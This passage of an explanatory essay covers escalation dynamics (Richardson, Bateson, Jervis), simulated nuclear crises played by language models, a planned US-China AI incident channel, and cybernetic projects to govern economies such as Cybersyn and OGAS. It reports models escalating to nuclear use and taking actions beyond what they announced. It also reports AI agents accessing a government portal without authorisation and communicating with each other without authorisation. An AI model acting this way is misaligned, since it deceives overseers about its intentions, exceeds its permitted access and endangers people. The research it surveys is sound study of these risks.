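Each of these measures needs a point where someone can apply it. CME could impose its five-second pause because every E-Mini order passed through its computers, and the radio arbiter worked because the agents had no other route to the network. AI agents that deal with one another through email, payments and websites often share no such point. Their operators would have to create one, or agree on a rule that each agent follows on its own, as senders on the internet do.

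## When do rival machines escalate a conflict?

Rival controllers work to undo each other's success, unlike the computers that share the internet. Rivalry can be a safeguard if AI systems expose one another's misconduct, but it can also push both sides to extremes that neither wanted. The mathematics describing this escalation predates the computer.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, drove an ambulance in the First World War and later tried to describe the causes of war in equations. Suppose two countries have armaments x and y. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, restate his model as follows:

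dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

dy/dt = l × x − b × y + h

Each country adds arms in proportion to its rival's arms, and k and l measure how strongly it reacts. It also cuts back in proportion to the cost of its own arms, and a and b measure this restraint. The grievances g and h are fixed, and make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. The race settles down if the product of the restraints is greater than the product of the reactions:

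a × b > k × l

This condition also determined whether two coupled machines were stable. The table shows what happens when each country has a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 1.

| Reaction of each country | Where each country's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | Nowhere: they grow without limit |

A country with no grievance, a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.5 is content with half as many arms as its rival. If its reaction is 1.1 instead, it wants 10% more arms than its rival, and two such countries cannot both be satisfied.

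A country that reacts weakly can stabilize an arms race with one that reacts strongly, because stability depends on the product of their reaction strengths. If one country reacts with a strength of 2 and the other with 0.4, the product is 0.8, and their arms levels settle at 15 and 7.

An observer would struggle to tell a stable race from an unstable one in its early years. If two countries start with no arms, each has 0.95 units after one year with a reaction of 0.9, and 1.05 units with a reaction of 1.1. After 20 years, each has about 9 units with a reaction of 0.9 and about 64 with a reaction of 1.1.

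Grievances can determine how an unstable race ends, although they do not affect the stability condition. If the reaction is 1.1 and each country has goodwill instead of a grievance (g and h equal −1), the race has a tipping point at 10. The countries arm without limit if both start above it and disarm completely if both start below it.

### How well the model fits real arms races

Richardson believed that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". He said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. A government in his model therefore cannot decide to react less strongly, foresee that its rival will match its next purchase, or offer a treaty. The equations describe only the growth of arms, not war itself.

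Richardson tested the model on the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The four yearly increases lay almost on the straight line his equations predict, but many other theories would fit four points. Later statistical work has had mixed results. India and Pakistan have shown some of the clearest signs of reacting to each other. For the United States and the Soviet Union, many studies found that a country's own past spending predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did.

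The model is therefore a poor tool for forecasting what governments will do. It may suit automated systems better, because a program that follows a fixed response rule acts without deliberating.

### Boasting and submission

Gregory Bateson, an English anthropologist, noticed a similar pattern in the 1930s while studying the Iatmul people of New Guinea. He called it schismogenesis, meaning the creation of division. In his essay collection *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he distinguished two forms.

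In symmetrical schismogenesis, each side responds to the other with the same behavior. If one group boasts and the other boasts back, each drives the other to boast more, and unchecked rivalry can end in open hostility. In complementary schismogenesis, the sides behave in opposite ways that reinforce each other. One group asserts itself and the other submits, which encourages more assertion and then more submission. Always giving way can therefore escalate a conflict, just as always retaliating can.

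Bateson later recognised symmetrical schismogenesis in Richardson's equations for rivalry. The complementary form needed a different equation, in which a side acts more strongly the further ahead it is. He also observed that the same circuit can correct itself or run away depending on its load and timing, much as a thermostat with a delayed response can.

He suggested that depending on each other for food, or facing a common enemy, might restrain both forms between two groups. A little of the opposite relationship might also help, as when a squire plays cricket with his villagers once a year. He thought trade was a weak protection, because European countries were already cutting back their trade as their rivalry grew.

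In Bali, Bateson found no schismogenic sequences among adults. Two men who had quarrelled could register the quarrel with the local ruler's representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine. The agreement did not reconcile them, but Bateson thought it kept the quarrel from escalating or easing. He relied on observation and interpretation, without measurements, and admitted that his hypotheses were too vague for any single case to test.

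### When defence looks like attack

In both Richardson's and Bateson's accounts, a conflict can escalate even if neither side wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two countries that want only safety can still threaten each other, a problem known as the security dilemma. One country builds up its forces to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the forces are for defence, so it builds up too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

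Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending, since whoever waits may lose, and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. The security dilemma nearly disappears if a country can buy fortifications that protect it and threaten nobody.

In Richardson's terms, countries react less strongly to each other's arms when some of those arms are recognisably defensive. Suppose each country reacts with a strength of 1.1 to arms that might be for attack. If half of all arms are plainly defensive and cause no reaction, the overall strength falls to 0.55, and the race settles at about 2.2 instead of growing without limit.

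Jervis also saw that restraint can be a mistake. It calms a frightened rival but may encourage an aggressive one, so a government must judge which kind it faces, often from behaviour that would fit either. Much of the disagreement about how to avoid war is about this judgement.

### What automation changes

If machines sped up every part of an arms race by the same factor, a stable race would stay stable, because both products in Richardson's condition would grow by the same factor. An unstable race would escalate faster. With a reaction of 1.1 and a restraint of 1, arms eventually double about every seven years. If everything happened a million times faster, they would double in under four minutes.

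Machines are more likely to speed up only the reactions. The budgets, elections and public weariness that restrain a country still move slowly. If automation raises each side's reaction from 0.5 to 5 while the restraint stays at 1, a race that would have settled at a level of 2 instead doubles about every two months.

Delay affects a rival differently from an overseer, whose late corrections can cause growing swings. Faria and Martynyuk added a delay to Richardson's equations and found that even a race that meets his condition for stability becomes unstable if the delay is too long. With restraints of 1 and reactions of 0.5, the limit is about a year, a third of what an earlier analysis suggested. They conclude that slow decisions make a balanced race fluctuate.

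But in their model, each country responds late to its own costs as well as to its rival. If only the response to the rival is late, no delay can destabilize a race that meets Richardson's condition, and delay slows a race that does not. With a reaction of 1.1, arms double every 14 years if each country reacts to its rival a year late, and every seven years if they react immediately. Governments should therefore notice the cost of their own actions quickly and take longer to answer a rival's.

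Automation can also raise the gain without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers on each side set a defensive system to respond 10% more strongly than the attack it detects, as a margin of safety. Each margin looks prudent on its own, but together the two systems form a loop in which each response is stronger than the last.

Faster exchanges leave people less time to reconsider. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the report, and decided it was a false alarm partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A machine that launched on the report would have removed this check. The false alarm came from sunlight reflected off clouds. A better machine might have spotted the error, but nobody had foreseen this fault.

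Automation might help or hinder efforts to tell defence from attack. Software can compare thousands of satellite images and detect that a new base has no attack aircraft. The distinction is harder to see in computer networks, since a program that enters a rival's network to watch for attacks uses the same access as one preparing an attack.

### The argument over a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, brought several of these concerns together in *Army of None* (2018). He warned of a "flash war", similar to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Military rivals have reason to build machines that react faster than people can, and to keep the rules those machines follow secret, so nobody can test how two rival systems will behave when they meet. If the systems start to escalate, they may do great damage before a commander understands what is happening,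 and no outside authority can pause a war the way an exchange paused trading for five seconds during the crash.

Suppose two automated systems take turns responding to each other's intrusions, once a second, and each response is 10% stronger than the last. After a minute, the intrusions are about 300 times as strong as the first. Two groups of officers following the same rule once a day would take two months to get that far, and someone would probably question the rule long before then. Speed mainly removes this chance to correct a bad rule, since if each response were 10% weaker, the exchange would die out at either speed.

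Machines might also make war less likely. They do not panic, tire or seek revenge. A crewless ship can wait to be fired on, whereas a captain with 200 sailors aboard may feel bound to shoot first. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying the strike could kill about 150 people and would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Machines can also watch a border continuously to verify a treaty, and software can follow a limit exactly even when its operators are angry.

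But a limit calms a rival only if the rival can check that it exists. Satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect a weapon's software, which an update could change overnight. Governments are also reluctant to show their code to an enemy who might look for ways to defeat it. Limits on where machines may go or how many a country may have are easier to verify than limits on how they decide.

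Automation can strengthen a threat by making it harder to withdraw. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This reduced control might deter an attack, but it might also make a false alarm fatal.

### Early experiments with language models

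Researchers cannot observe a war between automated systems, so they can instead have language models play the leaders of rival countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity.

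Most of the models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Some built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are useful mainly as a baseline.

That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and varied with details of the scenario.

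### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models did not see. Concessions scored below zero, nuclear threats began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for a battlefield) at 450 and threats of a strategic strike at 850. Full strategic nuclear war scored 1,000. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more severe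 than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each one appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
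| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, only 25% led the opponent to lower its own level of escalation.

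GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in scenarios without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. Payne concludes that safety tests should include time pressure. He notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story, and a handful of games is limited evidence.

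Payne compares the results with Jervis's ideas, but they also resemble both of Bateson's patterns. When Claude played itself, both sides answered force with force and used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. In open-ended games between GPT-5.2 and other models, one side's restraint encouraged the other to push harder. But when GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of a strategic strike. This fits Richardson's point that escalation depends on how both sides react, although each pairing played that scenario at most twice.

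Recognising an escalation spiral did not reliably prevent it. In one game, Claude wrote in its notes that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it noted an extremely dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway to avoid looking weak.

### Are games anything like wars?

Critics can reasonably object that no one dies in a simulated war. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model that escalated might also have been playing the game well, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again.

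Payne replies that the models behaved differently under identical rules, and that each kept its own style whichever country it played. That makes the experiment better evidence of how models differ than of how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used written scenarios instead of a game. The researchers asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and several Chinese systems.

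In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%.

These rates are lower than Payne's, but the risk accumulates over the many decisions in a crisis. If two sides each had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 54% of 20-turn crises. Real decisions are not independent, however, and a model's answer to a single question cannot show whether it would de-escalate or become more aggressive after its opponent replied.

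The answers also varied between runs, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. A government that relied on such a system could not count on consistent advice from one run to the next, and its rival would have even less idea what to expect.

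### Hotlines, pauses and human approval

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets a government explain that an alarming event was an accident, but the explanation weakens the rival's reaction only if the rival believes it. Payne's models could announce their intentions every turn, but once Claude chose actions of moderate severity or higher, 60–70% of them went beyond what it had announced. A rival has more reason to believe a message that it can check, such as a log of what a faulty system did or an order that visibly recalls an aircraft.

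An agreed pause slows the exchange instead of weakening it. If the two automated systems in the earlier example could respond only once an hour, 60 exchanges would take two and a half days instead of a minute. The response rule would be just as bad, but officials would have time to notice and change it. Both sides would also need a penalty for breaking the pause, like the Balinese men with their registered quarrel, because whoever keeps acting gains an advantage. It would help to agree on the terms in peacetime, before either side knows whom a pause would favour.

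A pause is weaker when one participant controls it alone. An opinion article in War on the Rocks warns that calls by AI companies to slow development may become "performative restraint", because the companies control the safeguards and much of the information needed to judge them. The same objection would apply to a government that promised to restrain its military AI but let nobody verify that it had done so.

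Human approval puts a person inside the loop. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final decision, but a language model may still influence the warnings and options that a leader sees beforehand. Like anyone who supervises machines, the leader also needs enough time and a source of information independent of that system.

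Governments can combine these measures. A rule might let machines immediately block intrusions into their own country's networks, since this is clearly defensive, but require a person to approve any action inside a rival's networks. Decisions that could escalate the conflict would then go through the slower, human loop.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to build a hotline for AI, after a first attempt that went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American delegates went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. That November, the two governments still agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control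 of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government uses "AI". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share.

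In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If they set the threshold for warnings too low, routine faults will bury the important ones, and if they set it too high, a warning may arrive after the other side has already responded.

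The channel was not yet finished in mid-November. On 11 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the direct channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development.

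Even a working channel between governments would be too slow to stop machines that exchange attacks every second, so it would also need an agreed pause. It would be more useful after an accident, when one government is trying to decide whether the other attacked it deliberately. VOA reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but if the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American operation, and a prompt explanation could have mattered a great deal.

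A government can explain an incident only if it knows about it. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The companies must also be able to recognise those incidents. According to War on the Rocks, unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until a security alert in July.

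## Can a society be steered by feedback?

Governments already regulate societies by feedback when they raise interest rates in response to rising prices or send inspectors where accidents are increasing. Less than ten weeks after Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in October 1948, a French friar asked whether a machine could take over the whole task.

### A machine to govern with

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian with an interest in logic, reviewed the book in Le Monde on 28 December. He was impressed by the new American calculating machines, one of which could work out a shell's path in thirty seconds, before the shell landed, while a skilled person needed two days. In the article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, he imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and markets, allow for how people react on average, and calculate what was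 most likely to happen next. A larger one, which he called a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine), might cover every political decision.

Dubarle compared politics to a game with many players and incomplete rules. He thought a state with a machine that could play this game would be the best-informed player at every level and the only one coordinating all the others. By playing well, it could leave everyone else to choose between rapid ruin and cooperation with its plan.

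Dubarle then explained why this might not work. The players react to each result, and their reactions change the rules, sometimes very quickly. That autumn the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election. Dubarle thought such forecasts could be stable only if most people were unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or if they willingly handed their decisions to a privileged few.

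Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers, which he later revised. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. It could not allow for the enormous range of things people might do, so it could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. He saw a more immediate danger that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. Leaders might also govern by methods as narrow as a machine's without having one, and he believed officials on both sides of the Cold War were already doing so.

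Wiener said only that this weakness had protected people "so far". He warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make the decisions people would have made, or even decisions they could accept.

Mathieu Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, explains Dubarle's article by the state of French computing. Louis Couffignal, who designed France's first large calculating machine, organised it like an office of human calculators, so a French reader would naturally see a computer as an administrator. Dubarle missed the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any calculation given the right program. By September 1950 he had also retreated from his prophecy, writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, the editor, Albert Béguin, attacked technocrats who wanted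 to run societies by statistics alone, a criticism much closer to Wiener's worry.

Triclot's *Has the cyber-world become a reality?* lists, among the principles Wiener might have endorsed, the idea that governing machines are an illusion. This fits a machine that governs by itself, but Wiener took seriously the idea of officials using such a machine. So did Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants. In a 1980 article, which the group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's, he argued that governing machines make their owners more effective but not wiser. France then had 120,000 computerised files, and the average citizen appeared in 200 of them.

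### What Chile built

The first serious attempt to regulate a national economy in this way began in Chile in 1971. Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had taken over all the major mining firms and dozens of other companies, and was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice, and Beer came to Santiago to direct the work. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is a history of the resulting project, Cybersyn, which had four parts.

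| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex machines linking firms to Santiago | In daily use |
| Cyberstride | Software that looked for unusual changes in factory figures | Covered just over a quarter of nationalised industries by May 1973 |
| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | Early versions, which failed their first tests against national statistics |
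| Opsroom | A room with seven chairs and wall screens, for making decisions | A prototype that never went into operation |

Engineers visited each plant, chose about five figures to watch, such as energy use, raw materials or the share of workers absent, and set a normal range for each. The firm sent its figures by telex once a day, and a single mainframe computer checked them. The software estimated whether an odd reading was a passing anomaly, a sudden lasting change or the start of a trend.

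If a figure left its range, at first only the firm's manager would receive a warning and a fixed time to solve the problem. If the problem wasn't solved in that time, the warning would go to a committee for the whole industry, and then higher, following the layers of Beer's viable system model. Beer called setting this time limit "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave the firm more independence.

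The system was small by later standards. A hundred plants with five figures each would send 500 numbers a day. The data were at least a day old, although Beer's early reports described control in real time. The team changed computers after processing delays on the first one passed 48 hours.

Even so, this was a great improvement on the government's earlier monthly or yearly reports. In the simple loop with a delay, a regulator working from readings 30 days old can correct only about 5% of a deviation per day before it causes growing swings. With readings two days old, the limit is nearly 80%.

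In daily practice, the local loop that was supposed to come first was missing. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results to the development corporation without first notifying the firms' managers.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 a strike by truck drivers, 40,000 of them according to the New Statesman, threatened to stop the distribution of food and fuel. The government turned the telex network into an emergency service. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, and recalled the indescribable noise of twenty machines in the command centre. Officials used the messages to find available trucks and open roads, and to send fuel and raw materials to the factories that most needed them.

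Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike and proved more valuable than the mainframe. People read the messages and decided what to do. The strike is therefore good evidence that fast communication helps in a crisis, but we can learn little from it about whether software could regulate an economy.

In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, the economist Sebastian Edwards (2026) tried to measure the benefit. He estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Using monthly data for twenty sectors, he calculated how much the truck shortage should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government prioritized did an average of 17 index points better than predicted. Four sectors chosen at random would show as large an advantage over the rest about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive at most.

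The protection also went mainly to sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and army help with distribution. Any of these might explain the protection without Cybersyn. Food and beverages, where firms most needed coordination, gained no measurable protection from their priority status.

The two leaders of the project drew opposite conclusions. Flores still found the system useful, but decided it could do nothing about inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit, which the United States had helped cut off. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption, and to have workers build the models of their own factories.

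A second truckers' strike, in August 1973, supported Flores's view. The telex network again showed which roads were open, but it could not stop people from attacking the trucks that used them. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew the government, which also ended the project.

People still disagree about what kind of system it was. Allende had asked for a system that would decentralise control, let workers participate and counter bureaucracy, but he also said companies would have to conform to the government's planning. Opposition critics called the system surveillance. In *Control*, an essay on cybernetics and society, the political economist Milton Mueller describes it as a failed attempt to run the economy from a central computing hub. For Medina, the conflict between central and local control was part of Allende's whole political programme, and the engineers reproduced that conflict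 in their design.

### Why the Soviet Union never built its network

The Soviet government had far more power over its economy than Allende had over Chile's, and its proposed network was much larger. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began planning it in 1962. The system, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, was to connect a computing centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones over telephone lines. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years.

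The historian Benjamin Peters explains in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that the plan was less centralised than it looks. Moscow would decide who could use the network, but authorised users could then contact each other without going through the centre.

Peters blames the failure mainly on competition inside the state. The network would have given whoever ran it detailed information about every ministry, so the ministries fought over it. When the Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, partly because it could strengthen the rival Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo approved computers for individual factories and ministries and put off the national network. Ministries then built hundreds of separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

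Many factory managers also had reason to prefer inaccurate information. A manager who hid spare capacity received an easier target the following year, and a network that reported stocks accurately would have ended this practice. Unlike the thermometer readings an engineer might use for feedback, the planners' data came from people whose bonuses depended on what they reported.

Peters contrasts this with the American ARPANET, an ancestor of the internet, which grew out of state funding and cooperation among researchers. He argues that the capitalists behaved like socialists, while the socialists competed like capitalists. Other explanations also have some weight, since Soviet computers and telephone lines were poor and some economists preferred market-style reforms to better planning. The history of OGAS shows why a planned economy resisted a regulator, but not how well the regulator would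 have worked, because nobody built it.

### Knowledge that the centre does not have

Long before either project, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner could obtain the necessary data, because much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a ship about to leave half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without needing to know why.

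He later made a stronger claim, that competition creates some of this knowledge. Nobody knows what a new product costs to make, or how many people will want it, until someone tries to sell it. A planner therefore cannot learn these things in advance by asking the people on the spot, however honest they are.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to the earlier argument. According to Mueller, he held that planners could replace markets with the equations of economic theory, and that the principles of automatic control in machines also applied to economies. In a 1960s article, Lange added that a computer could solve those equations in less than a second. Such speed answers an objection about computing power but doesn't give planners the data they need. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), an article from the American free-market organisation FEE, argues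 that today's algorithms also depend on meaningful economic information, however fast they run.

A better reply is that large retailers plan the movement of millions of goods among their own warehouses without holding an auction for each pallet. A planner with enough sensors might detect the half-empty ship without anyone reporting it. The planner could also discover new facts as entrepreneurs do, by running many small trials and expecting most to fail. But retailers still use market prices for what they buy and sell, and they go bankrupt if they plan badly, while a planner for a whole country would have neither check.

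### A society without a set point

Mueller's objection is different and would hold even if the centre had perfect data. A firm or a machine has a fairly well-specified objective, but a society consists of many people and organisations with different goals, including different views about who should be in control. Society has an order, but nobody chose that order or steers it as a pilot steers a ship.

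An old puzzle about voting shows how serious this is. Suppose three equal groups rank three uses for public money.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospitals | Schools | Pensions |
| B | Schools | Pensions | Hospitals |
| C | Pensions | Hospitals | Schools |

If two out of three groups preferred hospitals to schools, two preferred schools to pensions, and two preferred pensions to hospitals, a machine programmed to move money towards whatever the majority preferred would never stop moving it. This would happen even with perfect sensors and arithmetic, because the machine would have no set point.

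Beer's Cyberfolk proposal would have measured public opinion directly by putting a dial in every home. People would have turned it to show how happy they were with a government policy or a speech on television. Mueller objects that Beer never explained how turning the dial would lead to a law, or whether officials would have to obey the result.

A society can often agree on limits even when it cannot agree on a goal. People with opposite politics may all want the lead in drinking water kept below a certain level. In Britain, elected politicians choose the set point for inflation, currently 2%, and the Bank of England acts as the regulator, adjusting interest rates to meet it. This works for one quantity at a time. When two limits conflict, for example because lower inflation means higher unemployment, someone must decide which to relax, and the disagreement over goals returns.

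### Steering from outside

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that politics could steer even one part of society from outside. He drew on the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that continually produce themselves. For Luhmann, the economy responds only to payments, the law only to what is legal or illegal, and politics only to who holds power. Medina records that Maturana and Varela also gave informal lectures to the Cybersyn team.

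Luhmann concluded that each system can steer only itself. If a government bans a pollutant and sets a fine of £1 million, the courts treat the ban as another rule, while a factory's accountants treat it as a price. If a filter costs £2 million, the factory may keep polluting and pay the fine. The government has disturbed the economy, but what happens next depends on calculations made within the economy.

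Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist, answered that governments deal with organisations, which understand several of these languages at once. The factory employs lawyers and lobbyists as well as accountants. Officials can offer its owners a loan for the filter in return for a firm date, and keep a harsher law in reserve in case the talks fail. Scharpf had studied how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany responded to the economic crisis of the 1970s. He traced much of the large difference in their results to how well governments, central banks and trade unions coordinated their decisions.

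If the pollution stops because of an agreement, most people would say that somebody steered, though Luhmann could describe each of these bargains as several systems pursuing their own ends. Scharpf's answer is weaker where there is nobody to bargain with. A ministry can negotiate with five steel companies, but not with five million drivers. An agreement may also harm people who had no part in negotiating it.

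### A regulator inside its own system

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and a friend of Beer's, distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, or second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the account. A ministry that regulates wages also employs people, its inspectors have careers to protect, and its forecasts change what they describe. People behave differently when they know they are being measured. Cybersyn treated absenteeism as a sign of social unease, so a manager who expected trouble over that number could have marked more people present.

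Dubarle had noticed the same difficulty with polls. Suppose a city forecasts what share of drivers will use a bridge, and drivers avoid it when the forecast is high. If f is the published forecast and s the share that actually uses the bridge:

s = 0.8 − 0.6 × f

A forecast that 80% of drivers will take the bridge would be wrong, because only 32% would then take it, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists whenever people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Prediction is therefore not impossible just because the forecaster is part of the system.

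Finding the right forecast can still be hard. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that s = 1.1 − 1.2 × f, the accurate forecast would again be 50%. But if the city first forecast 60% and then published each day's result as the next day's forecast, the results would be 38%, 64%, 33% and 71%, with the swings still growing. If drivers learned to guess how the city made its forecasts, the equation would change.

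### Beer's defence

Beer's defenders reply that he did not propose most of what these objections attack. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview from The Santiago Boys, the historian of cybernetics explains that Beer regarded the world as too complex to calculate. The operations room was for making proposals, which the lower levels would discuss and send back, and its models were always open to revision. This fits Beer's rule of restricting a unit's freedom only as far as cohesion requires.

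This is a fair answer to Hayek, because a factory that solves its own problems uses knowledge that never reaches the centre. It helps less with Mueller's objection, since somebody still has to decide what cohesion requires. It also describes how the system was designed more than how it ran. *The Santiago Boys* quotes Pickering as saying that, as far as he knew, Chile never fully put the system's self-governing lower levels into practice, and Benadof's account of the daily routine agrees.

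*Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014), a historical review, argues that cybernetics favours neither freedom nor control, and that such systems reflect the beliefs of the organisations they serve. Chile's experience complicates this, because its government and engineers both said they wanted decentralisation but built the central part first when time was short. They could install a telex line to Santiago in weeks, but changing habits in a hundred factories would have taken years.

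### What a far more capable machine would change

Neither project tested an automatic regulator of an economy. Cybersyn covered part of one sector for about a year, under a financial blockade and two strikes, and OGAS remained a plan. The two projects therefore don't show that machines cannot run an economy, or that only the coup prevented Cybersyn from succeeding.

Some of their limits were plainly technical, such as having only one overloaded mainframe and 500 numbers a day to work with. A network of modern AI systems could read every invoice and estimate how each person would react, where Dubarle's machine used an average. Wiener's reassurance that the machine was too crude is therefore much less convincing now.

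Other obstacles do not depend on computing power. The three groups in the voting example have no common first choice however intelligent the machine is. A better computer would not have protected the Chilean trucks, or persuaded Garbuzov to let a rival see his figures. It might have made him more determined to refuse, since a more capable regulator threatens more people's positions. Firms and citizens would also have capable machines, and could use them to predict what the regulator will do and change their behaviour sooner.

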